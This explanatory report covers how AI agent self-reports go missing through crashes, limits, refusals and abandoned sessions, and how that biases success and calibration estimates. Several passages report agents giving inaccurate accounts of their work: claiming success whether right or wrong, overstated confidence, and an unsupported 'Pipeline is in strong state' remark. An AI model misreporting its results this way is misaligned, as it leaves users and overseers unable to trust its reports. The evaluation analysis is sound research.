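# Missing self-reports from AI agents and the bias they cause

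## What is an agent's self-report, and how does one go missing?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system, until it stops or something stops it. When it stops by itself, it usually ends with a self-report, which is a statement of how the task went, such as "the bug is fixed", "the flight is booked" or "two of the five files would not open". People who run agents count these reports to get a success rate. When the agent also gives a probability that it succeeded, they compare the stated probabilities with what happened to see how much to trust its confidence.

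An agent gives its self-report at the end of a run, so a run that crashes or that a user abandons may leave none. If such runs fail more often than the others, a figure computed from the reports alone describes a selected group. This error is called survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that came through some process of selection. Here, those cases are the runs that lasted long enough to produce a report.

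A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from launch to whatever ends it. The harness is the software that launches the agent, gives it tools, enforces limits and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent harness, which lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and grades them. This report uses "harness" for both because either can lose a report. The outcome is whether the agent did the task, as judged by a check independent of the agent. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The outcome still depends on how the check is written. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking test as written when it found a loophole in an airline policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's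 designers had foreseen.

### Claims, probabilities and summaries

The simplest self-report is a claim that the task is complete. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent working in a company's business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, suboptimal or wrong. The software returned errors for malformed requests but did not flag well-formed requests that broke company policy. Readers can learn little about the outcome from a claim that hardly ever varies, but they may learn more from its absence if most runs that end without one had run into trouble.

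A stated probability is more useful, at least in principle, because it can be slightly or badly wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates from 0 to 100 before, during and after attempts at 100 software tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates made afterwards averaged 73%, but 35% of its attempts succeeded. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual success rates. Overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate, here nearly 40 percentage points.

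These numbers came from a second agent, built on the same model as the one that did the work, which read the task and the proposed code and gave the estimate. This adds a way to lose data, because the reviewing agent can fail even after the coding has gone well. If a run stops early, an estimate due at the end is never made, but one taken before launch is kept.

Researchers often specify the exact format of the answer. In one prompt from *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a model must judge whether a customer-service agent completed its task and reply with only a guess of Yes or No and the probability that the guess is right. The researchers then calculate the model's confidence that the agent succeeded, which is the stated probability if the guess is Yes and one minus that probability if it is No.

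The third kind of self-report is a written summary of what the agent did and what went wrong. A summary can hold more information than a number, but it isn't always more accurate. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, includes a run in which the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 against a baseline of 3,395. The agent made remarks like this mid-run, after changing code or launching a job, without any measurement to support them. An analyst who replaces a missing final report with the last encouraging sentence in the transcript is therefore treating a forecast as a report.

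### From launch to report

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the guide to its kit for building agents on Claude models, describes a short run in which the agent writes its self-report only after finishing the work. The instruction is to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness opens a session and passes the instruction to the model. In the first turn (one round of model output and tool results), the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then produces a message without a tool call, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now", which is its entire self-report. The harness puts that sentence into a final result message along with the cost and token count.

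A run can fail before the model produces anything. Anthropic documents an execution error whose stop reason is empty when the failure precedes the first response from the model's servers. The only thing known then is that somebody launched an agent. Provider errors, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, can also occur mid-task. Many are transient, and a harness may retry.

Crashes are worse, because the program recording the run can fail along with the agent. Suppose the test suite in the first turn uses up all the memory and the operating system kills the process. *Handling Errors*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its Inspect evaluation framework, says that after an ordinary program error the harness shuts down cleanly, marks its log "error" and keeps every completed run. After a memory failure, a power cut or a forced kill, the log still reads "started", as if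 the run were in progress. In Anthropic's kit, a process or connection failure produces no result message.

Other runs end because they reach a limit set by the evaluator. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* covers caps on clock time, working time, messages, tokens, turns and cost, and recommends setting some of them because agents get stuck. In the auth.ts run, a cap of two tool-using turns would have stopped the agent before the edit. A time limit that fell between the third turn and the closing message would have stopped it after it repaired the file but before it reported the repair. When a run reaches a turn or budget cap, Anthropic's kit returns an error result that names the cap. According to HexDocs' *Handling Stop Reasons*, the manual for a third-party version of the kit, the result includes its text only when a run ends normally, but it always includes the cost and the number of turns.

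A self-report can go missing when a user stops an agent mid-task. Anthropic warns developers that messages from the interrupted task, possibly including its result message, stay in the stream. If a program sends its next request immediately and reads only one response, it receives these old messages, which then look like the second run's report.

A self-report can also go missing because the user abandons the session. For example, the agent asks permission to run a command, the user never comes back to answer, and the session stays open until somebody closes the laptop. Anthropic's kit has a notice for a host that is shutting down, after which the loop ends with the current turn. The agent still writes no closing statement unless that turn would have been its last anyway.

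When a model declines to continue or a content filter cuts off its output, Inspect's settings determine how the refusal is recorded. By default, Inspect does not treat a refusal as an error, so the run continues and the grader scores whatever the agent has produced. Changing one setting makes the same refusal an error, and Inspect ordinarily leaves errored runs unscored. The same refusal can therefore appear as a failure in one team's data and a missing score in another's.

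An agent can also finish its task but report in the wrong format. If the harness requires structured output and the model keeps failing to produce it, Anthropic's kit returns an error result after a set number of retries. A good report can also get lost after the agent has written it. According to Anthropic, the Python version of the kit raises an error when a single message exceeds the default limit of 1,048,576 characters. If an oversized tool result causes this error, the program reading the stream may never reach the agent's short report at the end. If Inspect crashes, the log will be missing any finished runs that the harness had not yet written to it. A separate buffer still holds those runs, but only for three days after the process exits.

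### What exactly is missing

An evaluator can still learn the outcome of a run when the agent's report is missing. After a time limit, the files are still there and the harness can run the tests on them. Inspect routinely scores such runs. This is the mildest case because the evaluator can compute a success rate without any reports, and only the comparison between confidence and success loses data.

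The opposite case is common in everyday use. For example, an agent says it has booked a flight, and nobody checks the database. The report is known but the outcome is missing, so a false claim passes as a success.

Some runs leave neither a report nor an outcome, for example because the agent's workspace disappeared in the crash. This can also happen by policy, when a harness is set not to score runs that end in an error. Inspect has an option to score errored runs on whatever state they reached, which recovers the outcome but not the report. This works only if the grader can handle half-finished work. Otherwise, the run keeps its error and gets no score.

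Survey statisticians also distinguish unit nonresponse, where a person returns no questionnaire, from item nonresponse, where the questionnaire comes back with a question left blank. For agents, unit nonresponse is a missing report, and item nonresponse is a report that lacks a field. LangWatch, which documents the final status line that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code emits, treats every field in that line as optional. A field may be absent because no line arrived, for instance after a crash, or because the line arrived without it. The two cases look the same in a spreadsheet unless someone records which one occurred. The line also includes a verdict on success, but the program produces that verdict itself, so it doesn't replace an independent check.

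Item nonresponse can make the surviving part of a report misleading. Suppose the two-part answer from *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* loses its guess but keeps its probability, 0.9. The confidence in success is then 0.9 if the guess was Yes, but 0.1 if it was No. A program that assumes Yes whenever the guess is missing will turn some of the most doubtful reports into the most confident ones.

### Three kinds of loss

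The harm from missing self-reports depends on why they are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the loss. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers had commonly assumed that data went missing totally at random, and Rubin urged them to consider the cause far more often. His paper led to the three-way division that is now standard, although some of its terms came later. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the 1976 paper defines "missing at random" but never mentions "missing completely at random".

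For each agent run, let R be 1 if the run left a usable self-report and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let X be what the harness recorded for every run, such as the model, launch time and expected task length. Suppose the evaluator learns Y only when R is 1.

The loss is missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1), meaning every run has the same chance of leaving a report. van Buuren's *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. For agents, the equivalent is a power cut that erases finished reports before the harness saves them. If the tasks started in random order, the runs waiting in memory are no more likely than others to have failed. The power cut must come after the work is finished, because a cut in mid-task also prevents success. That makes R and Y dependent, unless Y is defined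 as what the agent would have achieved without the power cut. Choosing between the actual and uninterrupted outcomes is part of choosing the estimand, the exact quantity the evaluator wants to estimate.

The loss is missing at random (MAR) if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Despite the name, the chance of a report may vary a great deal from run to run, as long as recorded facts account for any variation related to success. In van Buuren's example, the scale gives more blanks on a soft surface, and someone recorded the surface. Similarly, long tasks hit a time limit more often than short ones. The loss is MAR if the harness records each task's length and if, among tasks of equal length, the limit cuts off successes and failures at the same rate, for example because the provider's servers were slow that hour. The second condition is hard to meet, since UK AISI notes that runs which hit a limit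 nearly always score as incorrect.

In all other cases, reports are missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance of a report still depends on Y after the analyst has taken X into account. For example, an agent that cannot find the bug repeats the same useless command until it hits the step limit, and the run ends without a report. A successful run with the same model, launch time and task length does leave a report, so the first run's report is missing because the agent was failing.

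Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, define MAR and MNAR relative to a chosen set of variables, so whether a report lost in a crash is MAR or MNAR depends partly on that choice. If the harness also counted repeated commands in every run, and runs with equal counts reported equally often whatever their outcome, the looping agent's missing report would be MAR given that count. Their definition is also stricter than Rubin's because its condition must hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, not only the one that did.

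### Two invented agents

Agents A and B and all their numbers are invented. Each agent made 1,000 runs, and an independent check determined the outcome of every run, whether or not the agent reported it. Coverage, written π, is the share of launched runs that produced a usable self-report.

| Invented example | Runs launched | Reported runs | Successes among reported | Unreported runs | Successes among unreported | Coverage π |
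|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1,000 | 800 | 560 | 200 | 40 | 0.80 |
| Agent B | 1,000 | 980 | 637 | 20 | 5 | 0.98 |

A's unreported runs did so much worse than its reported ones that the loss cannot be MCAR. The table does not show whether it is MAR or MNAR. The 200 unreported runs could have been on long tasks, in which case a record of task length might explain the difference, or they could have looped because they were failing.

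An evaluator who has only the reports does not know how many of the unreported runs succeeded. For A, the file shows 1,000 launches, 800 reports and 560 successes, so 70% of the reported runs succeeded. If 140 of the other 200 runs had succeeded, their success rate would also have been 70%. With 40 successes, as in the table, it was 20%. The file is identical in both cases. Sorting the runs by task length does not solve the problem, because the success rate of the unreported runs is still unknown within each length. The file determines P(R = 1 | X), the share of runs that report, and P(Y = 1 | R = 1, X), the success rate among those that do, but not P(Y = 1 | R = 0, X), the success rate among those that do not. MAR is the assumption that these two success rates are equal, which the file cannot disprove.

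Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved the general result. They start from any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, keep everything it implies about the observed values, and replace only its prediction of the missing values with the one that MAR requires. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the original, and the two differ only in their predictions of the missing values. A statistical test of MAR against MNAR therefore works only if one already assumes a particular form of model. To distinguish the two without that assumption, A's evaluator would need information from outside the reports, such as an independent check on some of the 200 unreported runs.

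## Do test runs that break off succeed less often than runs that finish?

Runs that break off succeed less often than runs that finish in the two benchmarks that allow a comparison, usually by a wide margin. The size of the gap depends on what ended the run, and many evaluators discard broken-off runs before anyone learns whether they succeeded. The evidence is also only indirect for missing self-reports. It compares runs that ended properly with runs that did not, which is close to comparing runs with and without a self-report, but an agent can end its run properly and still leave no usable report.

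### Time limits

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, such as compiling old software or training a small text classifier. Each task has a time limit, but the harness tests the agent's work even after a timeout.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited version 2.0 of the benchmark and repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. They ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on both the old and the repaired version. Of the timed-out runs that the harness graded, 11.8% passed. Timeouts made up more than half of all failed runs on the repaired version.

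These two figures imply a minimum pass rate for the runs that finished. Let p be the pass rate over all runs and T the share of runs that timed out. The finished runs passed at a rate of (p − 0.118T) / (1 − T). Since at least half of the failures were timeouts, T is at least 0.5(1 − p) / 0.882. If half of all runs passed, at least 28% timed out, and at least 65% of the finished runs passed. That minimum is 55% if the overall pass rate was 40%, and 74% if it was 60%. Snorkel AI lists several well-known pairings with pass rates between 59% and 75% on the repaired version, so the 74% minimum is more realistic for strong agents. Under all three assumptions, finished runs passed at least about five times as often as timed-out runs.

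Part of this gap comes from differences between agents. The weakest pairings of model and harness time out most, such as the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Timed-out runs therefore include a larger share from weak agents than finished runs do, and probably a larger share on hard tasks. The gap could be smaller within a single agent. The harness also matters. Timeouts made up 68% of failures in Claude Code but 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two ran different models.

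A run that fails at the time limit might have succeeded with more time. Buchanan and colleagues tested this on some of the agents by raising the limit to as much as 32 times the original. At the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 percentage points lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The longer limit removed most of that gap, and for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini it cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Many of the timed-out runs had therefore only needed more time. Others would have failed anyway, since the agents still left some tasks unsolved at the longest limit, when few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models.

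Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks in version 2.0 had resource budgets too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The 11.8% figure therefore describes what timed-out runs had achieved by the time limit, not what the agents could have achieved with more time.

### Completion in browser tasks

The closest evidence to a direct comparison comes from web-browsing agents. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Agents attempted each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault, such as a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. Each run was limited to 40 actions and to 10 to 20 minutes, depending on the model. The researchers scored every run by the final state of the site's database, however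 the run ended.

An agent declares its run finished by taking a completion action. This is not quite a self-report, because the agent need not claim success. A run without the action has usually reached a limit or crashed. On the faulty sites, six agents read the page as text. Four of them took the completion action in 99% to 100% of runs, so there are almost no broken-off runs to compare with their finished ones. The other two took it in about 65% of runs, and three agents that saw only screenshots took it in 38% to 51%.

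The published rates for these five agents are enough to estimate how often their unfinished runs passed. The text version of Claude Opus 4.7 passed 31.6% of its 519 runs, or 164. About 336 runs ended with a completion action, and 45% of those passed, or 151. That leaves about 13 passes among the 183 unfinished runs. The other rows are calculated the same way, and all are approximate.

| Agent, on faulty sites | Pass rate with completion action | Pass rate without |
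|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 45% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | 42% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 35% | about 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 34% | 1% or less |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 6% | 5% |

Each row compares runs by the same agent, so the gap cannot come from weak agents, as it can in the Terminal-Bench figures, but it can still come from hard tasks. The exception is GPT-5.4 with screenshots, which hardly ever succeeded, so knowing whether a run finished barely helps predict its outcome.

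Yin and colleagues found that agents that finished less often did not tend to succeed more often when they did finish. The text version of Opus 4.7 failed 55% of the runs it declared finished, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which declared nearly all of its runs finished, failed 54%. The screenshot agents finished least often and failed 65% to 94% of the runs they finished. When an agent's hopeless runs drop out, its apparent success rate rises above its true rate, but its remaining reports do not become more reliable than another agent's.

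Many of the unfinished runs had got stuck. Yin and colleagues sorted 3,037 failed runs by their final behaviour and labelled 790 as retry loops, in which the agent repeated an identical action at least five times in a row. Retry loops made up about 72% of the sorted failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro with screenshots.

### Why failing runs reach the limits more often

Failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) counted the steps that three coding agents took on Lite and Verified, two selections from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each thought, action and result counted as a separate step. Failed runs were longer on average for every agent on both selections, by between 12.6% and 82.5%.

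The difference was widest for the agent OpenHands on Verified, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs 99. The failed runs also varied twice as much, with a standard deviation of 81 steps against 40. A hypothetical cap of 150 steps would be more than two standard deviations above the average successful run but less than one above the average failed run, so it would stop failing runs far more often than successful ones, even though the harness applies it to both regardless of the quality of the work. A cap would be much less selective for SWE-agent, whose failed runs were only 13% to 19% longer than its successful ones.

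A run that reaches a cap usually counts as a failure because it did not finish. Caps therefore cause some long runs to fail, even though those runs may appear to have reached the cap because they were already failing. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe one such case, in which an agent called Prometheus was working on a bug in the code checker Pylint, which ignored some of its settings when it searched folders. Prometheus hit a limit while trying to reproduce the bug. It then correctly worked out that Pylint was applying its filters too late, but it hit another limit while looking up how the settings worked and never wrote the fix.

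The order of events in failed runs suggests that caps do not explain everything. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on an earlier, 240-task version of Terminal-Bench, using seven models in three harnesses. Two people checked each run for the mistake that decided its outcome. In the median run, that mistake came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, so agents typically kept working long after the decisive mistake.

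Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point from which the agent never recovered. In another 24%, the agent kept repairing the wrong problem for a median of 21 further steps, and in 15% it repeated the same unsuccessful approach for a median of 17. Each extra step is another chance to reach a limit, run out of memory or lose a connection, which can leave the report missing. Zhao and colleagues studied only runs with complete records, though, so their figures may leave out the longest and most chaotic failures.

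### Runs without an outcome

Timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench and unfinished browser runs still receive a grade. In other studies, a run that breaks off has no outcome, so evaluators can only look for indirect signs of how it would have done.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The study varied the instructions, the model, the time limit and other settings in 432 combinations and ran each combination five times per task, for a total of 8,640 runs. Agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes to submit an answer. In 19.3% of runs they did not submit one in time, and those runs have no score.

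On a set of astronomy questions, 4.7% of runs ended without an answer, compared with 38.3% on RNA folding. Whether a run finished also depended heavily on chance, because on RNA folding 72% of the combinations finished in some of their five runs but not in others. Slow servers, which could cut off good and bad runs alike, probably explain little of this variation, because the speed at which each model generated text varied only moderately, and running code took up more than half of the time for every model.

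To see whether unfinished runs would have scored lower, Wiedmann and colleagues compared results under the short time limit with results under the long one. For the smallest model, more runs finished under the long limit, but the average score fell by 0.067 on a scale where 0 is the unaided model and 1 is the specialist software built for the task. Either the extra time did harm, or weaker runs now finished and pulled the average down. The fall shrank to 0.045 when the researchers kept only combinations with at least one finished run under every limit. It disappeared when they required at least three, with averages of 0.81 and 0.82. They concluded that part of the fall was a selection effect, because the short limit had kept weaker runs out of the average. For the largest model, by contrast, the longer limit raised both the completion rate and the score, so the late finishers did not lower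 its average.

Zhao and colleagues lost even more runs. Of the 5,040 they planned, 1,197 (24%) ended abnormally or never completed. They attributed this mainly to infrastructure and harness conditions, and excluded these runs because incomplete records were no use for studying how agents go wrong. To compare all 21 model-harness pairings fairly, they then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks, which were still missing 75 runs.

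The lost runs were concentrated in particular tasks. If every run had broken off independently with the same 24% chance, an average task would have lost five of its 21 runs, and fewer than one of the 240 tasks would be expected to keep all 21. Instead, the 89 tasks that Zhao and colleagues kept had lost less than one run each on average, while the other 151 had lost about seven each. This fits faulty infrastructure, because a broken task environment can stop every agent, but it also fits tasks that are long or heavy. In either case, the remaining tasks are not a random sample, so the 34% pass rate among the analysed runs is a poor guide to how agents would do on the tasks that dropped out.

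Buchanan and colleagues filtered their data similarly when they sorted runs into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. They removed the roughly 27% of runs that ended in other infrastructure errors, such as provider interruptions, sandbox crashes and failed logins, so the timeout figures above describe the remaining 73%. Runs can also be lost before they start. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble.

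### Is a memory kill random?

Researchers usually leave out infrastructure errors, reasoning that they have nothing to do with the agent's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested how far that holds for one common type of error. The experiment ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. Under the strictest setting, the system killed the agent's container, the sealed environment in which it works, as soon as it exceeded the task's allowance, so even a momentary spike in memory use could end a sound run. The loosest setting had no cap.

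Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under a strictly enforced limit to 2.1% when the limit was tripled, and to 0.5% when it was removed. The difference in success rates between the strict and tripled limits was within noise (p = 0.40). Anthropic reported that most of the crashing runs "would have failed regardless", because the agent was exploring and was never on the way to a correct solution. If runs had been killed at random, those rescued by a looser limit should have passed about as often as the others.

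That second piece of evidence is weak because the experiment is too small to show whether the rescued runs mostly failed or did as well as the others. The looser setting rescued 3.7% of runs. If 60% of them had passed, the overall success rate would have risen by only 2.2 points, hardly more than the spread of just under 2 points that Anthropic observed across the moderate settings. The claim rests on what Anthropic saw in the runs themselves, for which the post gives no count.

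Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points between triple allowance and no cap, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had passed, more than 2 points of that rise would still have come from runs that had not been crashing. Anthropic attributes this to agents being able to use methods that need a lot of memory. A tight memory limit can therefore stop some runs from finishing and also lower success among those that do finish and report. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where success was only 1.54 points higher with five times the memory, across ten runs on each of 227 problems.

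Whether a run is killed can depend on the agent's choices. In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing many standard data-science packages. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with Python's built-in tools and stay within the limit.

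Memory kills are not random, and knowing which task a killed run was attempting is not enough to correct the bias, because two runs on the same task can use very different amounts of memory. But a memory kill is weak evidence that the agent could not do the task. On bn-fit-modify, the killed run may have been following a good plan for a machine with more memory. If the harness recorded peak memory and installed packages, an analyst could at least compare killed runs with surviving runs that had worked in a similar way, provided that some memory-heavy runs survived.

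### Which breakdowns say most about failure?

Missing software caused the clearest case of a breakdown unrelated to ability. The AI company Z.ai found that the environments in Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacked a standard package, procps, and that its absence crashed agents running in Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's fixes to the environments, with the instructions unchanged, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. At least some of the runs that had broken off or failed could therefore have succeeded.

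Provider outages also seem unconnected with the quality of a run, but length matters again. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a fatal connection error (an invented figure), a successful OpenHands run of average length on SWE-bench Verified would break off about 5% of the time, and a failed run of average length about 9%. Because failed runs are longer, a fault that is equally likely at every step still removes a larger share of them than of successful runs. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it did not measure this formally.

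The ranking below is a judgement based on this evidence and on how each breakdown works. It reflects how strongly each breakdown is linked to failure at the moment the run ended, not whether the agent could have succeeded under other conditions.

| What ends the run or loses the report | Link to failure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that lasts until the step limit | Very strong | The agent has stopped making progress |
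| A refusal | Very strong | The agent leaves the task undone, whatever its ability |
| A time limit | Strong | Few timed-out runs pass, though more time rescues some |
| A cap on output tokens | Probably strong | The work is often unfinished, but some models simply write more |
| A memory kill | Moderate | Heavy tasks and heavy methods trigger it |
| A provider outage or sandbox crash | Weak to moderate | Long runs are exposed for longer, and some tasks have faulty environments |
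| A report lost after the work is done | Weak or none | The loss comes too late to affect the outcome |

An evaluator cannot apply this ranking to a file that records only "error". A crash during the tests could come from the agent's runaway program, a tight memory limit or a failing machine, and these belong in different rows. Whether each type should count as a failure in the published score is a separate decision.

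The mix of causes also changes as benchmarks change. Every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a flat limit of eight hours, which frontier models now rarely or never reach. The remaining errors are largely refusals and runs that exceed the cap on output tokens, and the maintainers removed two tasks because of refusals. Claude Sonnet 5, however, sometimes hit both the time limit and the token cap. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, so the same limits can prevent far more of one model's reports than another's.

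## What do interrupted and abandoned user sessions leave out?

In everyday use, a person can stop an agent or walk away at any moment, and usually no hidden test checks the work. A benchmark run that times out, by contrast, often still gets a grade. When a user closes a session early, the agent's final self-report and the outcome are usually both missing, leaving only the conversation and whatever the user did next. Runs are also harder to count, because one session can contain several tasks and one task can span several sessions.

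### Why users interrupt an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) follows Claude Code turn by turn. A turn here covers all the agent's work from a user's message until the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user interrupts, so it can include many of the shorter turns in the auth.ts example. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. The right-hand column below is an interpretation, not part of Anthropic's data.

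| Why the user interrupted | Share | What it suggests about the work so far |
|---|---|---|
| To correct the agent or supply missing technical context | 32% | It was going wrong or lacked a fact |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | There was trouble, though perhaps no wrong result |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | It was useful |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | It was probably good enough to use |
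| The user changed the requirements | 5% | Nothing, because the task itself changed |

About half of interruptions (49%) point to some kind of trouble, but at least 19% happen for reasons that don't suggest a problem. Scoring every interrupted turn as a failure is therefore too harsh, and dropping them all probably discards more bad work than good. When the user has changed the task, neither success nor failure is the right score, because they no longer want the original request finished.

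The timing of an interruption can help separate these cases. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave planning mode, although that action made up only 0.1% of all agent actions. The agent had just finished a plan and had not yet changed any code, so there was no work to judge. In a different session, a user asked the agent to edit a README file, but it started running installation commands. The user stopped it and sent the same request again, which is good evidence that the turn had gone wrong.

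How often people interrupt also depends on their experience. Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic attributes this mainly to a change in how people supervise. New users tend to approve each action in advance, whereas experienced users more often let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, so their higher interruption rate does not mean that the agent served them worse. An analyst who kept only uninterrupted turns would discard nearly twice as large a share of experienced users' turns as of newer users' turns, and a comparison between two agents could be wrong just because one agent's users are more experienced.

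### Leaving without a word

Abandonment is harder to interpret because the user gives no reason. Someone who leaves after an answer may have got what they needed, given up or left for an unrelated reason. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 episodes in which people asked an AI for buying advice. In 49, the user sent no relevant message afterwards. In the other 18, no user mentioned buying anything or dropping the idea. The study reports all 67 outcomes as unobserved, not as a conversion rate of 0%.

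Much of the silence in chat seems to follow failures, at least in the judgement of other models. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labelled 63% of them as containing a failure, and 79% of those failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", an abrupt and unexplained end. But most of these conversations contained a single user message, so they could not include a complaint about the answer. Among conversations with several turns, half of the failures were invisible. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-message prompts to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no real users saw the new answers, so nobody could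 have objected.

Figures from one company suggest that users of agents also leave without complaining. *What 27,000 AI sessions taught us about how people use agents* (Hegde) analysed a week of sessions with a data-analysis agent made by the software company Amplitude. Language models scored each session from its transcript and classed 7% as "dead ends", meaning complete failure. The median dead end lasted less than a minute, and dead ends showed less friction than sessions in which the user corrected the agent and it then recovered. A separate satisfaction score ran from −1 for an angry exit to +1 for genuine enthusiasm, and 97.7% of sessions scored 0.

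Hegde's headline success rate of 93% is probably too high. Hegde counts every session outside the dead-end class as a success, but 10% of the sessions in the "graceful recovery" class also failed, and that class made up 32% of all sessions.

### Judging success without a test

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from their transcripts, according to whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded, failed or had no clear goal. The analysis of success excluded the sessions without a clear goal, which made up 7.7% of the sample. A stricter measure, verified success, also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a matching commit, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user. Sessions classified as successful that lacked such evidence stayed in the total but did not count as verified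 successes.

Success rates depend heavily on the measure used. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task reached verified success in 15% of sessions but at least partial success in 77%. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 28% to 33% and 91% to 92%. The sessions counted only by the broader measure include partial successes and full successes that left no evidence. Verification also depends on whether people say they are satisfied. In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest verified success rate of the ten largest occupational groups, and Anthropic notes that they may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

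Anthropic also counted abandoned sessions, but only among those that hit trouble, such as errors, failed tests or visible frustration. It called a troubled session abandoned if the model classified it as a failure and the session produced no lines of code. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The definition leaves out anyone who gave up after the agent had written some code, and anyone who left before the trouble became visible. It can also include a user who stayed to the end of a task that never needed code. The study excludes runs launched with a single command and no conversation, so its success rates do not cover a substantial share of use, much of it automated.

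### A small study that kept unknown outcomes separate

*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (Ren and Ahn, 2026) sorts user sessions into four categories instead of just success and failure. The sessions came from SharpInsight, a Chinese-language business-analysis agent that the researchers' own team operates. A model recorded specific events in 107 sessions, such as a repeated request, and fixed rules then sorted the sessions. A session was blocked if the user abandoned it or showed frustration, and struggling if it contained any other sign of friction. A single-turn session with none of these signs was censored, meaning the rules assigned it no result. The rest were smooth.

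The rules classified 13 sessions as blocked, 34 as struggling, 14 as smooth and 46 as censored. The censored group is large because, as Ren and Ahn put it, a single turn "shows no process". The user asks, the agent answers, and no later message shows how the user took the answer. Of the 4,393 sessions in the agent's full log, 63.4% had only one turn.

Users redid two of the 13 blocked sessions (15%) and returned within an hour after five of them (38%). They redid none of the 14 smooth sessions and returned within an hour after three (21%). These differences are not statistically significant. The text gives no such rates for struggling sessions, but the answers in those sessions were nearly as good as in smooth ones. The lowest checklist score in a session averaged 0.78 for struggling sessions, 0.84 for smooth ones and 0.32 for blocked ones.

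Besides being small, the sample covers only one agent and one language. Ren and Ahn also deliberately included more hard sessions than a random draw would, so 13 in 107 is not the share of blocked sessions in ordinary use. They had a second model check the labels but had no human reference labels. The two models reached a kappa of 0.599 on whether a user had terminated a session, the event closest to abandonment. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and this value met the study's threshold of 0.60 only after rounding.

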